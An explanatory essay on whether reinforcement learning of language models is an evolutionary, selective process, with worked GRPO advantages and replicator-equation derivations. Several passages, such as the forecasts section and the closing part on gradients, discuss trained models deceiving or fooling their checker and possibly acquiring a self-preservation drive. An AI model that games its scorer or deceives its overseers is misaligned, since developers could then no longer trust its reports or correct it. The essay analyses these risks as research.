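# Reinforcement learning as artificial selection: is repeated training of AI models an evolutionary process?

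## The question and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after first training the models to predict text. The repeated cycle of trying variants and favouring the successful ones looks like evolution. Because people choose what to score, it looks even more like the breeding of dogs or pigeons. Whether the likeness is close enough to predict what sort of model training will produce is a harder question, and the answer depends on the details of how training works.

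### One training step

A language model receives a maths problem and answers it eight times. The answers differ because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to a set of probabilities. A checking program compares the final results with the known solution and finds that three are right and five are wrong. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how input turns into output, so that answers like the three right ones become more probable and answers like the five wrong ones less probable. The process then repeats with another problem.

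The weights define a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each response to an input. The reward is the number the scoring procedure gives a response, and an episode is one attempt, from input to reward. In maths an episode is a single answer, while for a model that repairs software it may include hundreds of actions. The example uses one of the simplest possible rewards, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same reward; RLVR means reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Where no answer key exists, developers often train a second model on people's comparisons between responses and use its ratings as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces that approach back to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

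Raw rewards do not go straight into the update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others that the model gave to the same question. The older method needed a second network, about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect; GRPO uses the group's average instead and saves the memory. The result of the comparison is the response's advantage:

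advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

With three ones and five zeros the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, about −0.77. The eight advantages are +1.29 three times and −0.77 five times, and they sum to zero. A different group would give the same right answer a different advantage:

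| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong |

In a group of eight answers, a right answer counts seven times as much when it is the only right one as when six others are also right. When all eight get the same score, the comparison gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. The replicator equation, biologists' standard formula for selection, similarly makes a type's growth depend on its fitness minus the population average.

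The gradient update uses these numbers to change the model's weights. For each answer, the algorithm computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that answer's probability fastest. It multiplies each direction by the answer's advantage, adds the eight results and moves the weights a short way along the sum. Because the same weights produce every answer, the step also changes the probabilities of responses that were not sampled. To restrain these changes, GRPO limits how much the algorithm can gain by shifting a token's probability in a single round and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

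In DeepSeek's training run, the model gave 64 answers to each question, drawn from a set of about 144,000, and the algorithm made one update after each round of sampling. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the whole answer's advantage. A pointless digression in a right answer therefore gains as much credit as the line that solved the problem. Over many samples, though, the digression should also appear in wrong answers, and the credit then largely cancels. DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which reduces this problem. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) notes that GRPO has since become a standard part of language-model training.

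In this procedure, the model never observes the reward, which the training code uses to decide how to alter the weights. The essay *Models Don't Get Reward* compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only those that do. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever received a biscuit. The essay concludes that reinforcement learning is a form of selection and that describing it in terms of incentives is inaccurate.

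### What evolution requires

The usual test of whether a process is evolutionary comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), he reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and there is a correlation between parents and offspring (heredity). He wrote that a population will evolve while all three hold.

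Lewontin's first version of the heredity condition was too strong because it required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007) gives a counterexample in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height gives that generation no advantage. Lewontin's later wording, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces, requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The resemblance can be weak. Even the improved conditions do not guarantee change, because a bias in inheritance can cancel the effect of selection. For example, if tall parents have more offspring but those offspring are a little shorter than their parents, the population's average height may stay the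 same.

The conditions do not require genes, competition for scarce resources, or even life. Two bacterial strains with more broth than they need undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin describes experiments in which RNA molecules copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. The original molecule and a mutant both took one minute to double, but when the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the original took 4.1 minutes and the mutant, which was resistant, took 2.0. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) extends the same reasoning to software, where a program can copy a data structure, alter the copy at random and keep the versions that score best. According to Godfrey-Smith, variation does not have to be random either. Selection can operate on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, but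 it may then explain less of the outcome. This qualification matters for gradient updates because their direction is calculated.

Culling is a separate case. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population of two types in which one dies of disease faster than the other and nobody reproduces. The proportions change, which is evolution by some textbook definitions. He mostly agrees with those who deny that it is evolution by natural selection, because deaths are only one part of that process. A developer who trains ten models and deletes nine has culled them, but the choice matters to evolution only if something descends from the model that was kept.

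### Who does the selecting

Darwin learned much of what he knew about selection from breeders, and he chose the term "natural selection" to mark its relation to human selection. In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his book on variation under domestication, he distinguished three kinds. In methodical selection, a breeder tries to change a breed to fit a standard fixed in advance. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy the others without intending to change the breed. Natural selection results from the struggle for existence, without anyone choosing. Darwin added that there is no sharp line between unconscious and methodical selection.

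In *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, Wasserman (2025) quotes Darwin's example of unconscious selection, a man who keeps pointers. The man gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those. He doesn't intend to change the breed, but over centuries the practice would change it. The fantail pigeon probably began the same way, with someone who liked a bird with a slightly larger tail and had no idea where that would lead. Breeders also don't control everything that happens to their animals. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* recounts Darwin's view that natural selection continues in environments humans have made.

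In AI, rewarding correct maths answers is methodical selection, with the standard written into code. A company that keeps whichever version of its chatbot users like best, without aiming for any particular trait, is closer to the man with the pointers. The nearest thing to natural selection would be AI systems that spread or disappear through their own effects on the world, with no one choosing among them. The distinction hardly matters to whether a process is evolutionary, and Godfrey-Smith gives it no theoretical weight within biology. It matters much more for forecasting traits, because knowing a chooser's standard helps predict what will spread. Darwin wrote in *Origin of Species* that human choosers can act only on "external and visible characters". The program that checks the maths answers has the same limit, because it scores the answer regardless of what process inside the network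 produced it.

The idea that reinforcement is a kind of selection is older than machine learning. Wasserman traces it from Edward Thorndike to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Thorndike rewarded cats with escape and fish when they worked the latch of a puzzle box, and their escape times fell. Skinner held that "accidental variations in behavior are selected by their reinforcing consequences", as mutations are selected by survival. He was describing selection among the behaviours of a single animal, which neither dies nor breeds in the process. In the 100-dog example in *Models Don't Get Reward*, selection acts on whole animals. Much of the disagreement about AI training comes from switching between these two kinds of selection without saying so.

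### Two meanings of "fresh instance"

The remark that training always starts from a fresh instance of the model causes similar confusion. "Fresh instance" can mean a new copy of the current weights, which begins an episode with no memory of earlier episodes but retains every earlier update. *Models Don't Get Reward* describes this as a model that acts, falls asleep and wakes with its mind slightly altered, more likely than before to take certain actions. The phrase can also mean a new training run that starts from random weights or from an untouched base model (one that has only learned to predict text), so the weights carry nothing over from previous attempts.

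The effect of repeated training depends on what "repeated" means, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model uses a certain shortcut 1% of the time, and each update raises the odds of the shortcut by 5%. Over 100 successive updates, with each episode starting from a fresh copy of the current model, the odds multiply by about 131 and the shortcut's probability rises to about 57%. If a developer instead starts 100 fresh runs and gives each a single update, each ends at about 1.05%. The developer may keep the best run, but the runs differ only by chance, and the last starts from the same 1% as the first.

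For fresh copies, changes clearly accumulate, so the question is whether a long series of changes to one set of weights counts as descent or is better described as one individual learning. For fresh runs, the question is whether there is any heredity. Choosing among runs is only culling unless something passes from one run to the next, such as the data, the scoring code or the settings that worked.

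A commenter on *Models Don't Get Reward* warns against taking the selection metaphor naively, as if training sampled from all possible starting weights and kept whichever did well. Training instead moves by small steps and tends to settle in broad regions of fairly good weights. If two policies earn the same reward but a slightly clumsier version of one would score terribly, training is less likely to arrive at that one. In a further exchange, a commenter defends the evolutionary comparison by arguing that evolution does not draw at random from all possible organisms either. Both sides end up agreeing that the metaphor holds when it includes repeated rounds of small variation and selection, but misleads when it includes only the final choice.

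### Five levels

Selection could operate at five levels of AI development, and a claim that is true at one level may not be true at another.

- Sampled responses, such as the eight answers to one maths problem. They differ, and their scores decide which gain probability.
- Dispositions inside one network: checking the arithmetic before answering, say, or flattering the user. Training can strengthen one and weaken another, but nobody can count them as one counts answers, because they overlap in the same weights.
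- Perturbed copies of weights. Evolution strategies, an alternative to gradient-based training, score many randomly altered copies of a network (30 at a time in the main experiments of Hoy and colleagues) and shift the weights towards the alterations that scored well.
- Whole training runs, which may differ in their random starting point, data or settings. Developers keep some and drop the rest.
- Model generations, meaning a released model and its successors. Developers may build a successor from the older weights, train it on text that the older model wrote, or begin again and keep only the recipe.

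### What people infer from the comparison

Whether repeated training counts as evolution matters outside the philosophy of biology because people base forecasts about AI on the answer. At least four such forecasts are in circulation. One is that AI systems will become selfish, since selection favours traits that help their bearers persist and spread. Another is that they will deceive, because a response that fools the scorer gets as high a score as one that deserves it. *Models Don't Get Reward* rejects the idea that models want reward but still lists deception among the possible failures.

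The third forecast is that trained systems will be tame. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that developers, like dog breeders, control both the environment and the standard of success, and that most dog breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay replies to the fourth forecast, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that trained systems will be indifferent to the goal of their training, much as humans use condoms even though evolution shaped them for reproduction. All four forecasts assume that training is selection, but they differ over which kind of selection it resembles and often, without saying so, over the level at which it operates.

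## Conceptual analysis: does repeated training meet the conditions for evolution?

Lewontin's conditions describe populations, so anyone who calls training evolutionary has to say which population is evolving. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) defines such a population as a collection of particular things that can evolve by natural selection (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' essay on the book). The model in training is a single thing rather than a collection, so it does not fit this definition.

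### One network is not a population

A network is one set of weights, and a gradient update slightly alters that set. Each version has exactly one successor, so no version can out-reproduce another. The network is also the only member of its population, so its fitness always equals the population's average fitness.

Philosophers of biology distinguish between transformational and variational change. *Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities* sets out the distinction. In transformational change, every member of a population goes through the same gradual change. The average height of a school class rises over a year, for example, because all the children grow. In variational change, the members can stay the same while their proportions shift, as when a basketball league becomes taller by dropping its short players. The paper holds that every theory of change before Darwin's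 was transformational. A network that changes with each update undergoes transformational change, as a growing child does.

The one exception is a training run that branches, which ordinary runs do not do. Developers often save copies of the weights during training. If they continue training from two saved copies and later keep the better one, they have a population of two for as long as both exist.

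### The answers vary and compete

The answers sampled from the network are a better candidate. Eight answers to one maths problem differ in method and result, and the checking program scores them differently. They also compete, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so when one answer becomes more likely, others become less likely. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2015) argues that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of populations that undergo natural selection in the fullest sense. Answers to the same question meet this criterion more fully than two strains of bacteria that have more broth than they need.

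Heredity is the difficult condition to meet. Suppose the model uses algebra in two of its eight answers and guesses in the other six, and only the algebra gives the right result. The update makes algebra more probable, so the next eight answers will probably contain more of it. The later algebra resembles the earlier algebra and exists partly because of it, but no later answer has a particular earlier answer as its parent. The failed guesses also contributed, because lowering their probability raised the probability of everything else.

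Whether a model's answers reproduce depends on what counts as reproduction. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* says that Darwinian individuals reproduce by causally producing entities of a similar kind. An answer comes close to doing this, because the algorithm calculates the update from the answer's own text, which serves as a sort of template. The answer's reliance on the training code doesn't rule out reproduction. Burian (2010), reviewing *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains that Godfrey-Smith calls genes "scaffolded" reproducers because they too rely on outside machinery, that of the cell. The main difference is that a new copy of a gene has an identifiable template, while a new answer comes from weights that every earlier answer has helped to shape.

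The same questions can be put to all five levels:

| Level | What varies | What counts as success | What is copied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | Method, wording and result | Scoring above the group average | Nothing directly; similar responses become more probable | Variation and differential success, with heredity only through the shared weights |
| Dispositions inside one network | The strength of habits such as checking or flattering | Contributing to responses that score well | Nothing; a disposition persists and grows stronger or weaker | Differential growth without reproduction |
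| Perturbed copies of weights | Random alterations | Scoring better than the other copies | Weights, blended into one average | All three conditions, but with an unusual kind of heredity |
| Whole training runs | Random start, data, settings | The developer keeps the run | Nothing, unless data, code or settings carry over | Culling by default |
| Model generations | Weights, behaviour, recipe | Developers build a successor from the model | Weights, text or recipe | All three conditions if weights or text pass on; doubtful if only the recipe does |

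The heredity of perturbed copies is unusual because the standard form of evolution strategies has no separate families. The algorithm adds up the random alterations, weighted by score, and moves one central set of weights along the sum. It then discards the copies and makes new ones around the new centre. Copies that scored well contribute more to the next round, but every new copy has the same parents. If the algorithm measures scores against the average, the centre also moves away from the worst copies, which gives them an influence on the next generation that dead animals do not have. A genetic algorithm, which copies the winners one by one and alters the copies, meets Lewontin's conditions without these oddities.

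### More and less Darwinian

Godfrey-Smith thinks populations can be Darwinian to different degrees, so he would not stop at a table of verdicts. Burian's review describes the scales Godfrey-Smith uses, three of which matter most. Heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. Continuity is high when small changes in a trait make only small changes to fitness. The third scale measures how much reproductive success depends on an individual's intrinsic traits. If lightning kills one of two twins before it can reproduce, the difference in their number of offspring is not due to their intrinsic traits.

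Paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution score high on all three scales, while marginal cases score low on at least one. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich) mentions empires, which grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. There is no agreed way to place AI training on these scales, so the placements that follow are rough.

Perturbed copies are the closest to a paradigm case of evolution. The computer copies the weights exactly, apart from the noise the algorithm adds on purpose, and small amounts of noise usually change the score only slightly. The score depends mostly on the copy's own weights, although luck also affects it if there are few test problems.

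Sampled responses have a more mixed profile. Their success depends heavily on intrinsic traits, since the checker scores only the answer. But it also depends on the other responses to the same prompt, since GRPO gives a right answer more credit when fewer of the others are right. Continuity is poor in maths, where one wrong digit turns a reward of 1 into 0.

A disposition's success depends much less on its intrinsic traits. Training assigns credit to the whole answer, so a habit of guessing is reinforced whenever a guess happens to be right, and this luck evens out only over many answers.

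Whole training runs score at the bottom of the heredity scale unless something passes from one to another, however strictly the developer selects among them. Heredity between model generations can be very high if a company builds the new model from the old weights, but a model's success may depend on price, marketing and timing. According to Burian, populations with high heredity and low scores on the other two scales will undergo extreme drift, because survival depends on circumstances. A behavior may therefore become common in later models only because the first model to have it came from a company with many customers.

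### The older claim that learning is selection

Skinner claimed that reinforcement selects among an animal's behaviours, and in "Selection by Consequences" (1981) he argued that the same causal pattern occurs at three levels. Natural selection shapes species, reinforcement shapes an individual's behaviour, and a further process of selection shapes cultures.

In 2001 the philosopher David Hull, with Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn, tried to define selection broadly enough to include evolution, the immune system and reinforced behaviour without making the word empty. Their definition required repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction affects what gets copied. Hull had earlier named two roles in such a process, replicators and interactors. Replicators pass on reliable copies, and interactors deal with the environment in ways that affect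 which replicators spread. In human evolution, genes are replicators and people are interactors.

Answers fit the role of interactor well, since the checker scores them directly. Nothing fits the role of replicator as well. The weights carry the results of each round forward, but there is only one set of them, so it cannot spread at the expense of another. Godfrey-Smith once found Hull's distinction between interactors and replicators helpful but now rejects it. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he argues that Lewontin's conditions require only one kind of thing, which varies, inherits traits and differs in reproductive success. Reinforcement learning has the same problem under this simpler test, because the answers vary and succeed while the weights carry the results forward.

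The chapter also makes two objections to the general claim that learning is selection. One is that theories like Skinner's exaggerate the role of pure trial and error. Evolution produced brains that can reason and plan, and people can improve an idea without testing every version in the world. A language model that works through several approaches before answering does something similar. The reward applies to the whole answer, and the checker never tests the abandoned approaches separately.

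The other, more fundamental objection is that rewarded behaviours don't reproduce. An immune cell multiplies if it happens to make an antibody that binds to an invader. After a rewarded behaviour, by contrast, something in the brain registers the good result and produces similar behaviour later. Godfrey-Smith therefore separates processes in which successful variants spread by reproducing from those in which a central mechanism retains them. GRPO belongs in the second group, and the training code is its central mechanism.

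Some definitions of selection are broad enough to include reinforcement learning. *Teleological Explanations and Selective Mechanisms* (González de Prado and Saborido) defines selection in general as differential reinforcement, which fits reinforcement learning exactly. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes evolutionary, selectional and replicative models of populations, each kind a subset of the one before. Responses in training fit a selectional model but not a replicative one.

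*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes that people can always define "Darwinian" to cover the case they care about, and that it is better to ask how useful the label is. For forecasting AI traits, it is useful up to a point. Predictions that need only differential success, such as "whatever scores well will become more common", apply to responses, but predictions that need reproduction do not. Genes can spread by being copied more often, even at a cost to the organism, whereas a response cannot copy itself and depends on the scoring procedure to favour it.

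In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026) use evolution to criticise reinforcement learning. Evolution usually works across generations, while reinforcement learning works within one lifetime, so they begin with theories of selection inside the brain. In one model they describe, a population of small networks works on a puzzle, and the activity patterns that solve it better spread to neighbouring networks. A brain that worked this way would actually copy these patterns, with variation, during a single life.

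They then divide evolution into two processes. One improves fitness at a known task. The other generates diversity, as organisms find new niches, alter their surroundings and survive by meeting a minimum standard rather than by scoring highest. They argue that the usual picture of learning as optimisation leaves out the second process. GRPO is an example, because it measures all answers to a question on one scale. A method that scores below average on that question becomes less likely to be used, even if it would have suited other problems better.

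Hamidi and Deacon also deny that evolution can explain agency. Evolution needs things that already maintain and copy themselves, and in their view an organism's goals come from its need to maintain itself. In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward, so the standard of success comes from outside the system. Their argument is conceptual and concerns brains and organisms, with no experiments on language models. Still, it weakens the inference that trained AI models will seek to preserve themselves because evolved organisms do. A drive for self-preservation is close to a precondition of biological evolution, but reinforcement learning works on a network that does nothing to preserve itself. Training could still produce such a drive if it raised the score.

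### The missing pool of candidates

A more direct objection from critics of the evolutionary comparison is that gradient descent does not select anything. Selection needs a pool of candidates, only some of which survive. Gradient descent calculates which way to move the weights of a single network and moves them, so there are no competing networks to select from.

The objection is correct for the first stage of language-model training. When a model learns to predict text, the training document already contains the next word, and the algorithm makes that word more probable without the model trying anything out.

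Reinforcement learning is different because the training data do not contain the response the model should give. A maths problem may come with its answer, but the model has to find a way to reach it. Its eight attempts are the pool of candidates, and a negative advantage is a kind of rejection. The checker's scores show which attempts succeeded, but not which of the billions of weights to change, so the algorithm uses calculus to work that out. Reinforcement learning therefore selects among responses that the model has tried, but calculates the change to the weights directly. A dog breeder working this way would choose the best puppies in a litter and then rewrite the mother's genes to make similar puppies more likely next time.

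The role of a gradient update in this comparison depends on whether the population consists of responses or sets of weights. Among responses, variation comes from the random choice of tokens, and the update plays the role of heredity because it makes later responses resemble earlier successes. The comparison therefore doesn't require updates to be random, as mutations are. Among weights, an update is directed change without selection, because the algorithm never tries a second set. Evolution strategies differ because they try out altered weights and score them.

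Some defenders of the comparison stretch the word "selection" too far when they say that gradient descent selects among all the small steps it could have taken. The alternative steps were never produced or tested, so they did not lose a competition. By the defenders' reasoning, an engineer who solves an equation for the thickness of a beam has selected among all possible beams.

A reinforcement learning update changes the probability of both the responses the model sampled and those it didn't, so a trait can become more common even if none of the sampled responses had it. Anyone predicting what training will produce has to consider these side effects as well as the scores of the sampled responses.

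### Whether training renews its variation

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, agree that gradient descent involves selection but think it happens only once. A network with random starting weights contains, by chance, a huge number of what they call weight patterns, combinations of connected weights that perform some function. Training strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. After training, no mechanism produces new patterns on top of the old ones. The immune system, by contrast, introduces new mutations as it selects.

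Erden and Faltings use this idea to explain why networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. A new gradient acts on the whole network, so it damages existing patterns instead of adding to them. This is an interpretation of training, and they do not count patterns or follow them over time. They also caution against matching each part of evolution with a part of machine learning. Their claim is about gradient descent in general, and concerns dispositions inside one network. Language-model reinforcement learning starts from weights already trained on a great deal of text, so its initial variation is far from random.

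Even if they are right about weight patterns, it does not follow that reinforcement learning can only sift what a model already does. In every round, the model produces new answers using weights that earlier rounds have changed. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes distribution explanations, of why some existing variants are common and others rare, from origin explanations, of how a variant came to exist. The botanist Hugo de Vries saw selection as a sieve, which cannot create what passes through it, so he thought it could supply only distribution explanations.

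Godfrey-Smith replies that selection changes the material on which the next variation acts. If an eye needs one more mutation in a rare genetic background, selection can make the eye more likely by first making that background common. The same could happen in training. Suppose a model checks its work in 1% of answers, and in 1% of those switches to a better method. The combination appears once in 10,000 answers. If rewards raise the rate of checking to 50%, the combination appears once in 200, before the algorithm has rewarded any switches.

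Repetition is essential to this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that Lewontin's conditions describe one cycle of Darwin's process, which can explain adaptation only when the cycle repeats. Godfrey-Smith contrasts Darwin with Empedocles and Lucretius, who imagined an early period when all sorts of creatures appeared and the monsters died off. Their story could not explain new structures because it had no second round of variation among the survivors. Reinforcement learning does repeat the cycle, but its variation can still run low because favouring one method makes others rarer. This matters for GRPO, which needs answers that differ in score.

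### Selection of a trait and selection for it

If responses undergo a kind of selection, we still have to establish which of their traits it favours. Lewontin's condition of differential fitness does not settle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the condition can be met whether or not the difference between the variants caused the difference in their success.

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the problem with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). The toy is a closed tube divided into levels by discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. It contains balls of several sizes. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection of green balls, but selection for small size, because colour made no difference to where any ball went.

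Training can produce the same confusion. Suppose that, in the group of eight answers with three right and five wrong, two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones set out their working in a table. The two right answers have an advantage of +1.29 each, and the wrong one has −0.77. The total is about +1.81, so the update pushes the model towards tables even though the checker evaluates only the final result.

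What happens next depends on why tables and right answers went together. If it was chance, the credit should roughly cancel over many groups. If laying out the numbers helps the model avoid mistakes, there is selection for tables, because they contribute to the success. If the model instead tends to use tables when it has already found a good method, tables will keep becoming more common without contributing to the success, like the green balls.

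The distinction matters most for the traits developers care about. A checker that rewards convincing answers selects for being convincing. If honest answers are usually the convincing ones during training, there will be selection of honesty too, but only as long as the two go together. Developers may not be able to tell from training records alone which trait led to the reward, since the records contain only the combinations of traits that happened to occur. To find out whether tables help, a developer would have to make the model answer the same problems with and without them and compare the results.

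## Mathematical results: when a gradient update equals a step of selection

A language model's responses do not reproduce, but training could change their probabilities as the replicator equation describes, where each response's probability grows according to how far its reward exceeds the average. One kind of gradient update follows this equation exactly. The more common kind follows a slightly different equation, and the difference affects which behaviours spread. The result is different again for whole networks.

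### Deriving the replicator equation

Suppose a model has several fixed behaviours for handling a task. It uses behaviour i with probability w_i and earns an average reward of r_i when it does, so its mean reward is R = Σ w_i r_i. Training can change only the probabilities w_i. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse this simplified case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

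A network doesn't store the probabilities directly. It computes a number called a logit, η_i, for each behaviour, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

w_i = exp(η_i) ÷ Σ_j exp(η_j)

Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, because only the differences matter. When the logits change, a behaviour's share therefore grows at a relative rate equal to its own logit's change minus the average change:

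(dw_i/dt) ÷ w_i = dη_i/dt − Σ_j w_j (dη_j/dt)

Ordinary gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the mean reward. A small increase in η_i raises w_i at the rate w_i(1 − w_i) and lowers every other share w_j at the rate w_i w_j. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R)

Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) point out in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* that the ordinary gradient changes logits by the same expression that the replicator equation applies to probabilities.

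Natural gradient ascent removes the discrepancy. The ordinary gradient treats a change of 0.1 in any logit as a step of the same size, although 0.1 on the logit of a behaviour with a 1% share barely alters what the model does, and 0.1 on one with a 50% share alters it a good deal. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the output probabilities. To do this, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, F, which for a softmax has w_i(1 − w_i) on the diagonal and −w_i w_j everywhere else. Multiplying F by the list of rewards gives w_i(r_i − R), which is the ordinary gradient. Undoing F therefore leaves the rewards themselves, plus an arbitrary constant that the softmax ignores. With −R as the constant,

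dη_i/dt = r_i − R

The average of these logit changes, weighted by the shares, is zero. Putting them into the formula for relative growth gives the replicator equation exactly:

dw_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R)

The extra w_i in the ordinary gradient can be interpreted as how often the model samples behaviour i. The model learns about a behaviour when it samples it, so a behaviour with a 1% share receives direct credit in about one answer in a hundred. The natural gradient compensates for this rarity. A population of organisms needs no such compensation, because each organism of a rare type reproduces on its own.

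### Three types, two rules

Suppose a model uses one behaviour in 90% of its answers, another in 9% and a third in 1%, with average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The mean reward is 0.18 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.235.

| | Common type | Middle type | Best type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Relative growth under the replicator equation | −0.035 | 0.265 | 0.765 |
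| Logit change under the ordinary gradient | −0.0315 | 0.0239 | 0.0077 |
| Relative growth under the ordinary gradient | −0.005 | 0.050 | 0.034 |

Under the replicator equation, the best type grows almost three times as fast as the middle type, relative to its size. Under the ordinary gradient the middle type grows faster, because there is nine times as much of it. (The last row comes from subtracting the average logit change, −0.0261, from each entry in the row above.)

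The gap widens if training continues. Under the replicator equation, each share at time t is proportional to its starting share multiplied by exp(r_i t). The best type overtakes the middle type at t = 4.4 and the common type at t = 5.6, and the middle type never leads. Under the ordinary gradient, with the same starting shares, the middle type becomes the most common at about t = 23 and rises to about 91% of answers, and the best type doesn't overtake it until about t = 114. The units of time depend on the learning rate, so only the order of events is comparable between the two rules. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient eventually eliminates every type except those with the highest reward, but a developer who stopped at t = 80 would have a model that used the second-best method nine times out of ten.

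*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) shows that, with only two behaviours, the ordinary gradient changes a behaviour with share x at a rate proportional to 2x²(1 − x)², while the replicator equation has x(1 − x). The ordinary gradient therefore moves at half the replicator's speed when x = 0.5, but at only about a fiftieth of it when the behaviour is rare, at x = 0.01. The shortcut in the earlier example, whose odds rose by 5% with every update, followed the replicator equation. Under an ordinary gradient with the same learning rate, its odds would at first rise by about 0.1% per update.

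The rules also differ when two types earn the same reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its answers and by drawing a diagram in 10%, and gets the other 60% wrong. Under the replicator equation, algebra and diagrams keep their ratio of three to one, so their shares approach 75% and 25% as the wrong answers disappear. Under the ordinary gradient, the logarithm of the ratio grows at a rate of (w_i − w_j)(r − R), which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so algebra becomes more common relative to diagrams even though it is no better. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this continues throughout training.

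*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified model of GRPO in which the checker makes mistakes. If the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the wrong answers vanish, and the right answer that was most probable at the start takes over. The paper calls this winner-take-all behaviour a feature of GRPO-style replicator dynamics. The standard replicator equation does not behave this way, so readers who rely on the name can miss the difference that matters most for predicting diversity.

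Practical training takes finite steps. A finite step of the natural gradient multiplies each probability by exp(step size × expected reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This formula appears in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025). With a step size of 1, the three types go from 90%, 9% and 1% to about 86.2%, 11.6% and 2.1%. This is one generation of selection in a population where each individual of type i has exp(r_i) offspring. According to *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021), one version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives, also follows the replicator equation in the limit of very small steps, if its estimates of expected reward are exact.

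In language-model training, developers usually pass ordinary gradients to an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. The resulting update isn't the natural gradient, so real training follows neither formula exactly. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes less difference than it might seem, because it scales all the advantages for a question equally and keeps their order.

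These results imply that a forecaster should look at what a model already does before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose the best-scoring behaviour is a way of deceiving the checker, and the model rarely tries it. The replicator equation predicts that this behaviour will spread quickly, but with ordinary gradients, a mediocre method that the model already uses often may delay its spread for much of the run.

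### The Price equation and the single lineage

All of this concerns behaviours within a policy. To ask the same question about whole networks, it helps to have an equation that separates selection from other kinds of change. Biologists use one named after George Price, which Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies to machine learning:

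change in mean trait = Cov(fitness, trait) + E(fitness × change in trait)

Fitness here is a type's new share divided by its old share, so it averages one across the population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when types with more of the trait grow faster, and E is the population average. The covariance is the selection term. The other term, the transmission term, covers changes in the types themselves, such as offspring that differ from their parents.

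The derivation takes two lines. If type i has share q_i and trait value z_i, and primes mark the values after the change, then

Σ q′_i z′_i − Σ q_i z_i = Σ (q′_i − q_i) z_i + Σ q′_i (z′_i − z_i)

The first sum on the right measures the effect of changes in shares with the traits held fixed, and equals the covariance. The second measures the effect of changes in the traits, weighted by the new shares. Nothing in these steps depends on biology, so the equation holds for anything that has shares and traits.

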